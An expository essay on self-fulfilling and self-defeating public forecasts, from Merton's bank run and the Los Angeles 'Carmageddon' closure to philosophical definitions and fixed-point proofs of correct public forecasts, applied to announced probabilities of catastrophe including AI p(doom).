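# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating public forecasts of catastrophe

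## How publishing a forecast can change the event

Some forecasts change the chance of the event they describe because people act on them. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it moves the actual chance of the event closer to the announced one, and self-defeating if publishing it moves the chance further away, though scholars dispute the exact definitions. The effect occurs in banking, elections, commodity markets and road traffic. It is especially awkward for warnings of catastrophe, including the probabilities of AI disaster that researchers and company leaders now announce, because those who issue them usually want the disaster not to happen.

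The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and explained it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing, and a large part of its resources is easy to turn into cash. One Wednesday, depositors start to queue for their money because of a false rumour that the bank is insolvent. No bank can repay everyone at once, so depositors who believe the rumour have good reason to withdraw their money before others do. The growing queues frighten more depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. Merton says it would have survived for many years without the rumour, but whoever started the rumour can now cite the failure as proof that it was true.

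Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions of its return because nobody who hears them can do anything about the comet. He took this to be a difference between human affairs and nature, which is slightly too simple. Floods and epidemics are natural too, but people who hear a forecast of one can build defences.

Merton used the bank as a parable, and his real subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, many Black workers who were shut out of union jobs had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike, which made the accusation true. Merton had some evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, since Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions admitted Black workers.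 He also gave an example closer to catastrophe, in which two governments believe war between them is inevitable. They arm against each other, each mistakes the other's defensive moves for offensive ones, and their preparations help to bring on the war.

In a footnote, Merton named the opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy but did not pursue it. A "suicidal prophecy" changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. A well-measured example came later in Los Angeles, in July 2011, when contractors had to close ten miles of Interstate 405 for a weekend to demolish half of a bridge. About 300,000 travellers use that stretch on a typical summer weekend day. A county supervisor coined the word "Carmageddon", the mayor promised "an absolute nightmare", and news outlets predicted queues reaching the Mexican border, 150 miles away.

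*Carmageddon in Los Angeles* (Taylor and Wachs, 2014) compared traffic counts from the closure with the average of four ordinary midsummer weekend days. Traffic fell by more than half on the 405 north and south of the closed stretch, and it fell on freeways across Southern California, with detectable reductions more than 50 miles away. Most drivers cancelled their trips rather than switching to public transport or travelling on other days. Ridership on a bus route parallel to the closure dropped by more than 20%, even though the transit agency had added service. Trips were faster for those who did drive, and the *Los Angeles Times* article *In ‘Carmageddon,’ some see road map for the future* put the trip from Encino to downtown at 20 minutes, down from 30 two weeks earlier.

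The drop in traffic on the 405 is weak evidence that the warning worked, because a closed freeway keeps some drivers away by itself. The drop on distant freeways is better evidence, and so is the second closure, a little over a year later, when officials toned down their messages and the press paid less attention. Drivers then gave up far fewer trips, and traffic rose on the streets near the closure. The comparison is imperfect because drivers had also learned from the first weekend that they could get around, but Taylor and Wachs had already seen the same thing within that first weekend, when people started driving again as the predicted jams failed to appear.

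*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) uses bank runs and traffic jams as its two model cases and explains the difference between them by how people respond to what they expect others to do. A depositor is a "tracker", who acts as she expects others to act. She leaves her money in the bank if she expects a large enough share of depositors to do the same, and otherwise withdraws it, so news of a run makes her join it. A driver choosing between two routes is a "hermit", who does the opposite of what she expects others to do. She takes a route if she expects few enough drivers on it, so news of a jam there makes her take the other. Many warnings of physical danger work more simply, because people's responses don't depend on what they expect others to do. For example, a household that hears a wildfire is likely clears the brush around its house.

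In 1928, twenty years before Merton's essay, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would set off reactions that made it wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Two later papers were more hopeful. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied market prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts in a paper published the same year. They argued that under certain mathematical conditions a forecaster can publish a correct forecast despite its influence. The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king who fulfilled an oracle's prophecy by trying to escape it. Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2020 and call prediction that influences what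 it predicts "performative prediction".

### Private forecasts, public forecasts and the response function

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts, which the forecaster announces to people whose actions can affect the outcome, from private forecasts, which the forecaster keeps from those people so that they cannot affect the outcome. The Harvard economist W. L. Crum told graduate students about one forecast that stayed private. In the summer of 1929, an assistant at the Harvard Economic Service, which sold monthly reports on the economy, saw signs in its charts of a sharp downturn. Crum saw nothing in current business to justify the alarm and feared that a gloomy report from such an influential source could itself do harm. The published report did not mention a downturn.

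The unannounced risk, r0, is the chance of the catastrophe if nobody publishes a forecast. The stated probability, a, is the chance given in a public forecast. People react to the forecast, so the actual chance of the catastrophe may then differ from both r0 and a. The response function R gives this actual chance for every probability a forecaster might publish, so R(a) is the chance of the catastrophe once a forecaster announces a. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a function of this kind for any predicted quantity that lies between two limits, such as a share of the vote, and here that quantity is a probability.

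For Halley's comet the response function is flat, with R(a) = r0 for every announcement a, so a good private forecast is also a good public one. Most of the theory of forecasting assumes this case, and *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), a mathematical paper on forecasts of yes-or-no events, calls it the usual setting. For Merton's bank, R rises with a because more depositors withdraw when they think a failure is more likely. When a warning prompts people to take precautions, R falls as a rises.

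A public forecast is correct if the actual chance after publication equals the announced chance. The announced chance a is then a fixed point of the response function R, meaning R(a) = a.

Suppose that engineers in a river town estimate, correctly, that the levee has a 60% chance of failing this spring if they stay silent. So r0 = 0.6. If they publish a forecast, the townspeople pile up sandbags, and they pile up more of them the worse the forecast is. Every ten percentage points in the announced probability take five points off the actual one:

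R(a) = 0.6 − 0.5a

| Announced chance a | Actual chance R(a) | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60 points too low |
| 30% | 45% | 15 points too low |
| 40% | 40% | none |
| 60% | 30% | 30 points too high |
| 100% | 10% | 90 points too high |

If the engineers publish their private estimate of 60%, the town's sandbags cut the risk to 30%, which makes the published estimate wrong. Announcing 30% would also be wrong, because the milder warning leads to fewer sandbags and leaves the risk at 45%. The engineers can find the forecast that stays correct by solving a = 0.6 − 0.5a, which gives 1.5a = 0.6 and a = 0.4. If they announce 40%, the town does a moderate amount of work and the risk falls to 40%. This forecast is self-fulfilling by the definition above, even though it makes the flood less likely, because it moves the risk from 60% to the announced figure.

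The forecast that best protects the town is an inaccurate one. If engineers announced that the levee was certain to fail, the risk would drop to 10%, and their forecast would be off by ninety points. Engineers who cared only about accuracy would announce 40%, while those who cared only about the town's safety would announce 100%, provided they expected people to keep believing them.

The example simplifies reality in two ways. First, announcing 0% has the same effect as silence, whereas real reassurance can lead people to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken, making R(0) higher than r0. Second, the engineers know the response function. A real forecaster has to estimate it, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera points out that this is a lot to ask.

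### The probability of a single catastrophe, and p(doom)

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on several hundred days, others can check whether it rained on about 70% of them. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. A catastrophe that can happen only once provides no such record. Its probability expresses a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects the event given their evidence. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% finds it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. If the catastrophe does not happen, that outcome fits a 10% forecast well and a 1% forecast only slightly better.

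For a single event, nobody can calculate the "actual chance" R(a) in the response function from past frequencies. The most workable reading is that R(a) is the probability someone would give to the catastrophe if they knew everything relevant, including that the forecast a is now public. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) takes a similar approach, using a function that maps the prediction a forecaster reports to the belief the forecaster then holds. An honest public forecast is a fixed point of this function, meaning that a forecaster who announces 40% still believes 40% knowing that the announcement is out. Proper scoring rules grade forecasts in a way that rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, but they do this dependably only when the forecast has no effect on the event.

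P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, is currently the best-known forecast of a single catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and on the web forum LessWrong, and spread to the general press in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes it as a subjective probability and notes that "doom" usually covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. People have no earlier cases to count and no standard method of calculation, so they base their figures on their judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will handle it.

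Two people can give the same probability of doom from AI and mean different things by it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that any such probability come with a definition of the event, the circumstances in which people deploy the AI, a time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the figure. It also distinguishes a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the permanent loss of humanity's future. People could recover from a catastrophe, and they could also permanently lose control of their future through gradual changes in institutions, without any single disaster. A probability that covers only sudden disasters will be lower than one that also covers gradual loss of control.

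Some published figures specify both the outcome and the date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) cites one from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores its users' forecasts. In March 2026, the mean estimate on Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, and AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

A forecast can name a precise event and date without making clear whether the speaker has allowed for the effect of the warning. A person who says 20% may mean the unannounced risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if everyone carries on as though nobody had warned them. Or the person may mean the chance that remains after governments, companies and the public have heard such warnings and responded. Two engineers in the river town who agreed about the levee, the sandbags and the neighbours could therefore announce different figures,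 with one giving the unannounced risk of 60% and the other giving the 40% that remains after the town responds.

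## What counts as self-fulfilling and what as self-defeating

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". This is narrower than "a forecast that moves events towards itself", because the belief has to be false at first. The depositors in his bank example fit Merton's definition, as does his student who is so convinced he will fail an exam that he worries instead of studying, and then fails.

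### Whether the belief has to be false

The rumour at the bank was about the present, so it could be false on Wednesday and true by the end of Thursday. A forecast that the bank would fail by Friday is about the future, and since the bank did fail by then, the forecast was never false. The philosopher Roger Buck raised the general problem in *Reflexive Predictions* (1963). As Harel (2026) recounts in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Buck saw no clear meaning in calling the same prediction of the same event false at one time and true at another. He instead compared how the prediction turned out with how it would have turned out if the forecaster had kept it private.

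Sometimes there is no earlier fact that would make the belief true or false. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who expect violence from an unruly crowd and attack it indiscriminately, after which the crowd fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand. It makes more sense to ask whether it would have dispersed without violence if the police had held back. If so, their belief helped to create the violence. Biggs therefore requires the belief to be "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different one could have taken its place and led to a different reality.

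Biggs also adds a condition that Merton left implicit. At least some of the people involved must think their belief reflected reality when it actually created it. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where each driver keeps left because she expects the others to, and everyone knows why. Biggs admits that the condition is less clear for social theories. A Marxist who expects a revolution and joins one may partly realise that believers like him are making the theory true.

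For public forecasts, it is better to drop this condition. The engineers in the river town could explain on the front page that 40% is the risk after everyone has read the forecast and filled sandbags. Nobody would misunderstand the forecast, and it would still have moved the risk to 40%.

### Buck, his critics and Kopec

Buck used the term "reflexive prediction" for both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. In his main example, an agricultural economist foresees too much wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise. Buck called a prediction reflexive if and only if it meets four conditions:

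1. It would have had a different truth value if its "dissemination status", meaning whether it was public or private, had been different.
2. That status was causally necessary for the people involved to hold beliefs that affected the outcome.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if the forecaster had published it.
4. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least surprised the predictor, the person calling the prediction reflexive, or that person's audience.

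Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”*, praised the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions. But the distinction makes Buck's account fit disasters poorly. Suppose a flood service issues a warning every spring and residents always move their cars uphill, as the service intends. Nobody is surprised, so the warning fails the fourth condition, even though it changed the outcome just as the wheat forecast did.

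Harel finds another gap, which appears when growers ignore a published forecast for years and then come to trust it. The forecast was public all along, so a change in their belief, not in its dissemination status, explains why they changed their planting. Harel also objects that Buck's reference to "social actors" settles by definition a question that Buck and Grünbaum disputed, whether only human affairs contain such predictions. Harel prefers "agents", which could in principle cover aliens, robots or advanced AI systems.

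George Romanos proposed a simpler test in 1973, which became standard. A prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps make it true or false. Mary Vetterling (1976) removed the wording from this test. Harel thinks Romanos's test is too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers the open journals in his field will publish, and his figure is one more than they otherwise would. He then publishes the prediction in one of those journals, which makes it correct. The prediction passes Romanos's test even if nobody reads it.

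In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) criticised Romanos for requiring that publication be sufficient to bring about the predicted event. Publication can be sufficient for an event that would have happened anyway, in which case the prediction has not fulfilled itself. Kopec instead asked whether publication is sufficient to change the prediction from false to true or from true to false, and called predictions that pass this test "strongly reflexive". But this test still excludes almost every prediction in the social sciences, because it excludes any prediction whose truth depends even slightly on chance.

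Kopec illustrated the problem with an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters. Ten undecided voters will each choose by flipping a coin. If nobody publishes a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten vote for him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Smith can now win only if all ten undecided voters choose him. The broadcast raises Jones's chance from about 0.1% to about 99.9%, but the prediction is not strongly reflexive because the broadcast does not guarantee his victory. Kopec therefore introduced "weakly reflexive" predictions, whose publication changes the probability of the predicted event. They are weakly self-fulfilling if the probability rises and weakly self-frustrating if it falls.

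*The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe 2018) raises a problem for this measure. Its example is based on 1981 experiments in which Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames measured how much of their own resources people would contribute to a public good. A strong version of the theory of free riding predicted that they would contribute nothing. People usually gave 40% to 60% on average, though economics graduate students gave only about 20%. Lowe imagines that experimenters tell some participants the prediction, and that these participants then give 20% while the others give about 50%. The prediction has brought behaviour much closer to what was predicted, but the effect is tiny on Kopec's measure because the chance that everyone gives exactly nothing was almost zero beforehand and still is. Lowe would instead measure how much closer publication brought the outcome to the prediction.

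### Two questions about a stated probability

Forecasts of catastrophe often give a probability rather than predicting flatly that the event will happen. Kopec left these forecasts for later work, noting that an announced 90% chance of victory might move the actual chance closer to 90% or further away. The definition used for the river town already measures closeness in this way. In terms of the unannounced risk r0 and the actual chance R(a), a forecast is self-fulfilling if

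|R(a) − a| < |r0 − a|

and self-defeating if the left-hand side is the larger one. If the two sides are equal, it is neither.

Publication makes the catastrophe more likely if R(a) is above r0 and less likely if it is below. This is separate from whether publication brings the risk closer to the announced figure. A flat prediction of catastrophe amounts to announcing 100%, so any rise in the risk also brings it closer to that figure. For figures between 0% and 100%, publication can do one without the other.

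Suppose the risk of war between two rival countries is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast. An announcement of either 50% or 10% starts 20 points away from that risk, and what happens next depends on how people respond:

| Announced chance | Response | Actual chance afterwards | Gap afterwards | Forecast | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both countries arm | 40% | 10 points | self-fulfilling | higher |
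| 50% | Both governments open talks | 10% | 40 points | self-defeating | lower |
| 10% | Mediators relax and go home | 35% | 25 points | self-defeating | higher |
| 10% | Both countries stop arming | 15% | 5 points | self-fulfilling | lower |

Risk in the table is lowest under the least accurate forecast. The reassuring forecast of 10% is accurate to within five percentage points if it calms the rivalry, but if it makes the mediators complacent, the countries are in more danger than if there had been no forecast.

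Medicine has examples of the combination in the first row. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) point out that when treatment is scarce, as ventilators can be in a pandemic, clinicians may reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome. A patient with a poor forecast then goes untreated and becomes more likely to die. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that accuracy is an ambiguous notion when predictions influence who gets what. Here, the forecast might be right only if the patient does not get a ventilator.

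Measuring the gap between the forecast and the actual risk gives a strange result when people overreact. If announcing a 50% risk of war sets off an arms race that raises the actual risk from 30% to 80%, the gap grows from 20 points to 30. The forecast then counts as self-defeating, even though the risk moved in the forecast's direction and many people would call it self-fulfilling. The terms could instead be defined by the direction in which the forecast moves the risk, but then a forecast could fulfil itself and become less accurate.

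If the risk would be 30% without a forecast, a forecast of 30% cannot be self-fulfilling, because any change that publication causes moves the risk away from 30%. Publication can bring the risk closer only to a figure that would have been wrong if the forecaster had stayed silent, so part of Merton's falsity condition still holds.

### What a single outcome can show

We can't tell which row of the table applies from whether war breaks out. Suppose the 10% forecast makes the mediators complacent and the risk rises to 35%. The forecast is self-defeating, but there is still a 65% chance that peace holds and the forecaster appears to have been right. War would be some evidence that the risk was higher than announced, because it is three and a half times as likely at 35% as at 10%. But it would not refute the forecast, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. "Defeated" therefore has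 to describe how publication changed the chance of war.

Kopec suggested that assessing forecasts of this kind would have to involve scoring rules such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 50% therefore scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If a 50% forecast of war is published, the score cannot show whether publication fulfilled the forecast by raising the risk to 40% or defeated it by cutting the risk to 10%.

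Harel compares the accuracy of a theory's predictions before and after people come to believe them. This is meant to avoid the question of what would have happened without the forecast, which nobody can observe. Suppose the wheat economist's unpublished forecasts are correct. He then publishes his theory, growers believe it and plant less, and the next forecast is wrong. The earlier successes support the idea that the growers' reaction caused the failure, whereas earlier failures would have cast doubt on it. The method is useful for harvests, but for a single catastrophe, any comparison between r0 and R(a) rests on a judgement about what people would have done without hearing the forecast.

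A prediction that comes true can be evidence against the theory behind it. Kopec shows this with three voters, A, B and C, who each flip a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst theorizes that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win. When the voters don't hear the prediction, X has a 3/4 chance of winning if the theory is true and a 1/4 chance if it is false, so a win for X supports the theory.

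Now suppose the analyst announces the prediction publicly, and this leads A to flip first and tell the others the result. If A is voting for X, the others flip their coins as before. If A is voting for Y, they both vote for X. X is now certain to win if the theory is false, but still has only a 3/4 chance if it is true. If X wins, the prediction is correct, but the win is evidence against the theory.

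Kopec saw cases like this as a possible threat to theory testing in the social sciences. Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, replies that the effect is a statistical bias, which standard econometric methods can in principle remove. That may work where researchers have data on many elections, but it helps little with a single catastrophe.

### Conditional warnings, threats and forecasts that would have come true anyway

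Suppose an engineer warns that a levee has a 60% chance of failing if the town does nothing. If the town then fills sandbags and the risk falls to 30%, the warning is still correct, because it was conditional on the town doing nothing. But the sandbags would make an unconditional forecast of 60% wrong. The risk if the town does nothing may also be higher than the risk if no forecast is published, since some residents might have filled sandbags anyway.

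Speakers often leave a forecast's condition unstated. Suppose a doctor tells a heavy drinker that he will be dead in two years, and the patient stops drinking and lives. The doctor can reasonably say that "if you keep drinking" was understood. But any forecaster whose predicted catastrophe doesn't happen could say the same, so this defense is weak unless the forecaster stated the condition beforehand or the audience clearly understood it.

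A warning that states a condition can still change the probability it gives. Suppose an analyst announces that a bank has a 10% chance of failing unless the government steps in. Depositors read this and withdraw their money, and the bank is now almost certain to fail without government help.

A threat can be worded like a conditional warning, but the person making it intends to cause the harm if others don't comply. A government that says it will bomb a neighbour's reactor unless the neighbour admits inspectors is stating its own intention. Engineers who issue a conditional warning about a levee cannot decide whether it fails.

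A forecast is harder to distinguish from a threat when the speaker controls part of the outcome. Suppose a bank's largest depositor announces that the bank will probably fail. If she has studied its accounts and expects others to withdraw their money, she is making a forecast. If her own withdrawal would make the bank fail and she is demanding better terms, she is making a threat. But if she plans to withdraw only to protect herself and wants nothing from the bank, her announcement is an honest forecast based partly on her own plans, and it could start the same run as the threat.

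*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth. Forecasts can also come true without having had any effect, so Biggs distinguishes the two by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. For example, a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted may give her harder work, and the pupil may do well because of it. If the pupil would have done just as well with a teacher who thought her mediocre, the belief only reflected her ability.

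Medical researchers can test directly whether belief affects an outcome. They give some patients a painkiller openly and others the same drug through a drip without their noticing, and any extra relief in the first group comes from belief. Economic historians studying bank failures have to test this indirectly, by checking whether a bank's finances and outside economic shocks predicted its failure. If they did not, a self-fulfilling panic becomes a plausible explanation.

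A belief can also be an excuse for something people would have done anyway. Merton argued that white Americans withheld money for Black education because they believed Black people were inferior, then cited the small number of Black graduates as proof. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely a rationalisation of hatred and fear. If so, changing the belief alone would not have led white Americans to provide the money, and the case would not meet his definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, a government that already wants a war may cite a forecast of war as its reason for arming.

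Whether a forecast would have come true anyway can depend on its deadline. Suppose an insolvent bank would have closed later in the year, but a published forecast of its failure starts a run that closes it on Thursday. If the forecast was that the bank would fail within the year, it would have come true without being published, even though publishing it caused the run. A forecast that the bank would fail that week was self-fulfilling, because the bank would otherwise have stayed open longer.

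## Whether a correct public forecast always exists

The engineers in the river town could publish a correct forecast because one figure, 40%, was still true after publication. Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasters could never find such a figure, because reactions to an authoritative forecast would always make it wrong. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, many economists of the 1920s hoped to predict the course of the economy with new statistical methods, but Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone were not enough. He thought the same difficulty affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

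### The regress of corrected forecasts

A forecaster can try to allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose the risk of a banking crisis is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast, and banks take more precautions the higher the announced risk is, so that

R(a) = 0.4 − 0.5a

for announcements up to 80%. At 80% the precautions remove the whole risk, and for higher announcements it stays at zero. If the forecaster announces 40%, the risk falls to 20%. She could announce 20% instead, but this milder warning would leave the risk at 30%. Announcing 30% would make it 25%, and announcing 25% would make it 27.5%. Each correction changes what the banks do, so each corrected forecast is wrong too. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani wrote that this infinite regress was the original reason for believing that correct public prediction in the social sciences might be impossible.

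The regress shows only that these particular forecasts are wrong. As in the river town, the forecaster can find the correct figure by solving R(a) = a, which here gives about 26.7%. Announcing 26.7% leads banks to take precautions that lower the original 40% by 13.3 points, to 26.7%.

In this example the corrected forecasts approach the right answer. Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem worked this way, with the forecaster catching up with the public after a series of failed predictions. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that this was a tempting mistake. Suppose the banks react more strongly, so that R(a) = 0.6 − 1.5a for announcements up to 40%, and the risk is zero above that. Announcing 60% removes the risk, so the forecaster corrects her figure to zero. But announcing zero leaves the risk at 60%, so her corrections alternate between 60% and zero forever. A correct forecast still exists,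 because announcing 24% lowers the risk from 60% to 24%. The forecaster can find this figure by solving the equation before she publishes anything, so the public never has to hear the wrong ones.

Convergence does matter to a forecaster who learns only from what happens after each announcement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result in machine learning, where engineers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own predictions have influenced. If the measure of error meets certain conditions, the model converges when its predictions affect the data weakly enough.

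### The replies of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for an ordinary commodity. Suppliers act on the price they expect, so a published forecast can change their decisions and therefore the actual price. The model reduces to a response function R for prices. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that R has a fixed point if R is continuous and the price stays within set limits.

*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967), a paper for the research organisation RAND, reprinted their modest conclusion that people's reactions need not always make a public forecast wrong. But they had shown that a correct public forecast is possible only for cases where a correct private one is, and they did not say which cases those are. This is a large gap for an unprecedented catastrophe, since nobody has a reliable way to work out the risk even in private.

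Herbert Simon had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek, as Perdomo notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Simon's paper was about opinion polls, which can shift votes towards leading parties (the bandwagon effect) or towards trailing ones (the underdog effect), as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues define these terms in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

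Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and the actual vote shifts by one point for every five points the forecast is above 50%. With a bandwagon effect, publishing 55% raises the candidate's share to 56%, and the correct forecast is 56.25%. With an underdog effect, publishing 55% lowers it to 54%, and the correct forecast is about 54.2%. In both cases the pollster can publish a correct figure by adjusting the private estimate by about a point.

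Real effects may be smaller than this. Rochberg cited a research review that found no evidence that polls and early broadcasts of results had a large net effect on elections, though there was some evidence of several small effects. Lammers and colleagues report that published studies still differ on the strength of the bandwagon and underdog effects.

### A proof for a single probability

The general argument assumes that the response function R(a) lies between 0 and 1, as every probability does, and that R is continuous. Continuity means roughly that a very small change in the announced risk makes only a very small change in the actual risk. Let f(a) = R(a) − a, the amount by which the actual risk exceeds the announced risk.

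1. If the forecaster announces 0, then f(0) = R(0). This cannot be negative, because the actual risk cannot be below zero.
2. If she announces 1, then f(1) = R(1) − 1. This cannot be positive, because the actual risk cannot be above 100%.
3. Since R is continuous, f is continuous too.
4. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is zero or more at one end of an interval and zero or less at the other end must equal zero somewhere on the interval.
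5. So there is an announcement a* with f(a*) = 0, which means that R(a*) = a*.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a pencil-and-paper version of the proof. In a square, the announced figure runs along the bottom and the actual figure up the side, and a dashed diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where the two are equal. The response function is a line inside the square from the left edge to the right edge. If it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal. Each point where it does is a correct forecast, and there may be several.

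A forecaster who knows R can also use the proof to find a correct forecast on paper. In the banking example, she first considers announcing 50%. The risk would then be 15%, so 50% is too high and a correct forecast must lie below it. Announcing 25% would leave a risk of 27.5%, so 25% is too low. A correct forecast therefore lies between 25% and 50%, and each further trial halves the range.

The intermediate value theorem is enough for one number, but some forecasts give several numbers that affect one another. Suppose engineers publish flood risks for two towns on the same river. A worse forecast for the upper town leads it to build higher walls, which send more water down to the lower town. A worse forecast for the lower town keeps its volunteers at home, so fewer of them go to help the upper town. If a is the announced risk for the upper town and b for the lower, the actual risks might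 be

Upper town: 0.5 − 0.3a + 0.1b

Lower town: 0.4 + 0.2a − 0.4b

The engineers have to solve both equations together, because the correct value of a depends on b. The solution is about 41.1% for the upper town and 34.4% for the lower.

The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that such a solution exists for any number of quantities but doesn't provide a method for finding it. The theorem applies to any continuous function that takes each point of a square, a cube or a similar solid region in more dimensions to a point in the same region, provided the region includes its boundary. The possible announced risks for two towns form a square, and those for three towns form a cube.

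### When the response jumps

The continuity assumption is doubtful for catastrophes, because institutions often act only when a figure crosses a threshold. Perdomo's everyday example is school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

Suppose governments act against a danger only when the announced risk is at least 10%. If they do nothing, the risk is 30%, and if they act, it is 2%:

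- R(a) = 30% if a is below 10%
- R(a) = 2% if a is 10% or more

No single forecast is correct. Governments ignore any forecast below 10%, which leaves the risk at 30%, and act on any forecast of 10% or more, which cuts the risk to 2%. On the graph, the line drops from 30% to 2% at a forecast of 10%, so it never meets the diagonal, where the forecast equals the risk. The most accurate single forecast is 10%, which is eight percentage points too high. Any lower forecast is more than twenty points too low.

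The forecaster can still correctly warn that the risk is 30% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act. But if she combines the two figures into one unconditional probability, that probability will be wrong.

Whether a jump in R can rule out a correct forecast depends on the jump's direction. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing when the announced risk is below 20%, and a 90% chance when the announced risk is 20% or more, because depositors panic. R jumps upward at 20%, but announcing 5% is still correct. A correct forecast always exists if R never falls as the announced risk rises, however many times R jumps.

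To see why, let A be the set of announcements that are not too high, meaning those with R(a) ≥ a. This set always contains zero. Let s be the smallest number that no announcement in A exceeds. For every a in A, s ≥ a, so R(s) ≥ R(a) ≥ a. No a in A exceeds R(s), therefore, and so R(s) ≥ s. This means that the risk after announcing R(s) is at least R(s), so R(s) is also in A and cannot exceed s. Hence R(s) = s, and s is a correct forecast.

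Grunberg and Modigliani described continuity as sufficient but not necessary for a correct public forecast to exist. Downward jumps, where a slightly more alarming forecast suddenly makes people much safer, can leave no forecast that would be correct once published. An effective warning of catastrophe may produce such a jump.

Uncertainty about the threshold for government action can smooth out the jump. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 15%. Announcing 10% then has an even chance of triggering action, and each further percentage point raises that chance by ten points. Between 5% and 15% the response function becomes R(a) = 0.44 − 2.8a, and the correct forecast is about 11.6%. Governments then act with a probability of about 66%, and averaging the 2% risk if they act and the 30% risk if they don't, weighted by the probability of each, gives 11.6% again.

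How much this helps depends on why the threshold is uncertain. If ministers' decision is unpredictable even to someone who knows everything relevant, 11.6% is the actual risk. If the threshold is already fixed but the forecaster doesn't know it, 11.6% is her honest estimate, but someone who knew the threshold would put the risk at either 30% or 2%.

### Whole votes and the limits of mathematics

Simon treated a candidate's share of the vote as a continuous quantity, although votes come in whole numbers. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that this was an illegitimate use of continuous variables. The cosmologist John Barrow agreed in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Barrow was answering Steven Durlauf, a reviewer of his book *Impossibility*, who thought this criticism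 missed the point about self-consistent prediction.

Aubert and Barrow are right that the theorem doesn't cover discrete cases, and some of these have no correct forecast. Suppose an analyst may only name the winner of an election between Smith and Jones. Whichever candidate she names, his supporters stay at home and the other wins, so both possible forecasts are wrong. A yes-or-no forecast of a catastrophe has the same problem if people prevent the catastrophe when they expect it and otherwise let it happen.

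Even when no forecast of a candidate's vote count would be exactly right, one is usually very close. Suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the actual count by more than ten. A forecast of no votes cannot be too high, and a forecast that every voter will choose the candidate cannot be too low. So somewhere in that range there are two forecasts, one vote apart, where the lower is not too high and the higher is not too low. The error changes by at most eleven votes between them, so at least one of them is wrong by no more than five votes, which is negligible in a national election. The objection that a correct forecast may not exist has even less force against a stated probability of catastrophe, which can take any value from 0 to 1 although the catastrophe either happens or doesn't.

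Aubert also questioned whether mathematics alone can establish facts, even facts about what is possible. He is right that only observation can show whether real voters respond smoothly to polls. But Simon was answering the claim that people's reactions must spoil a public forecast, and one consistent model in which they don't is enough to refute it.

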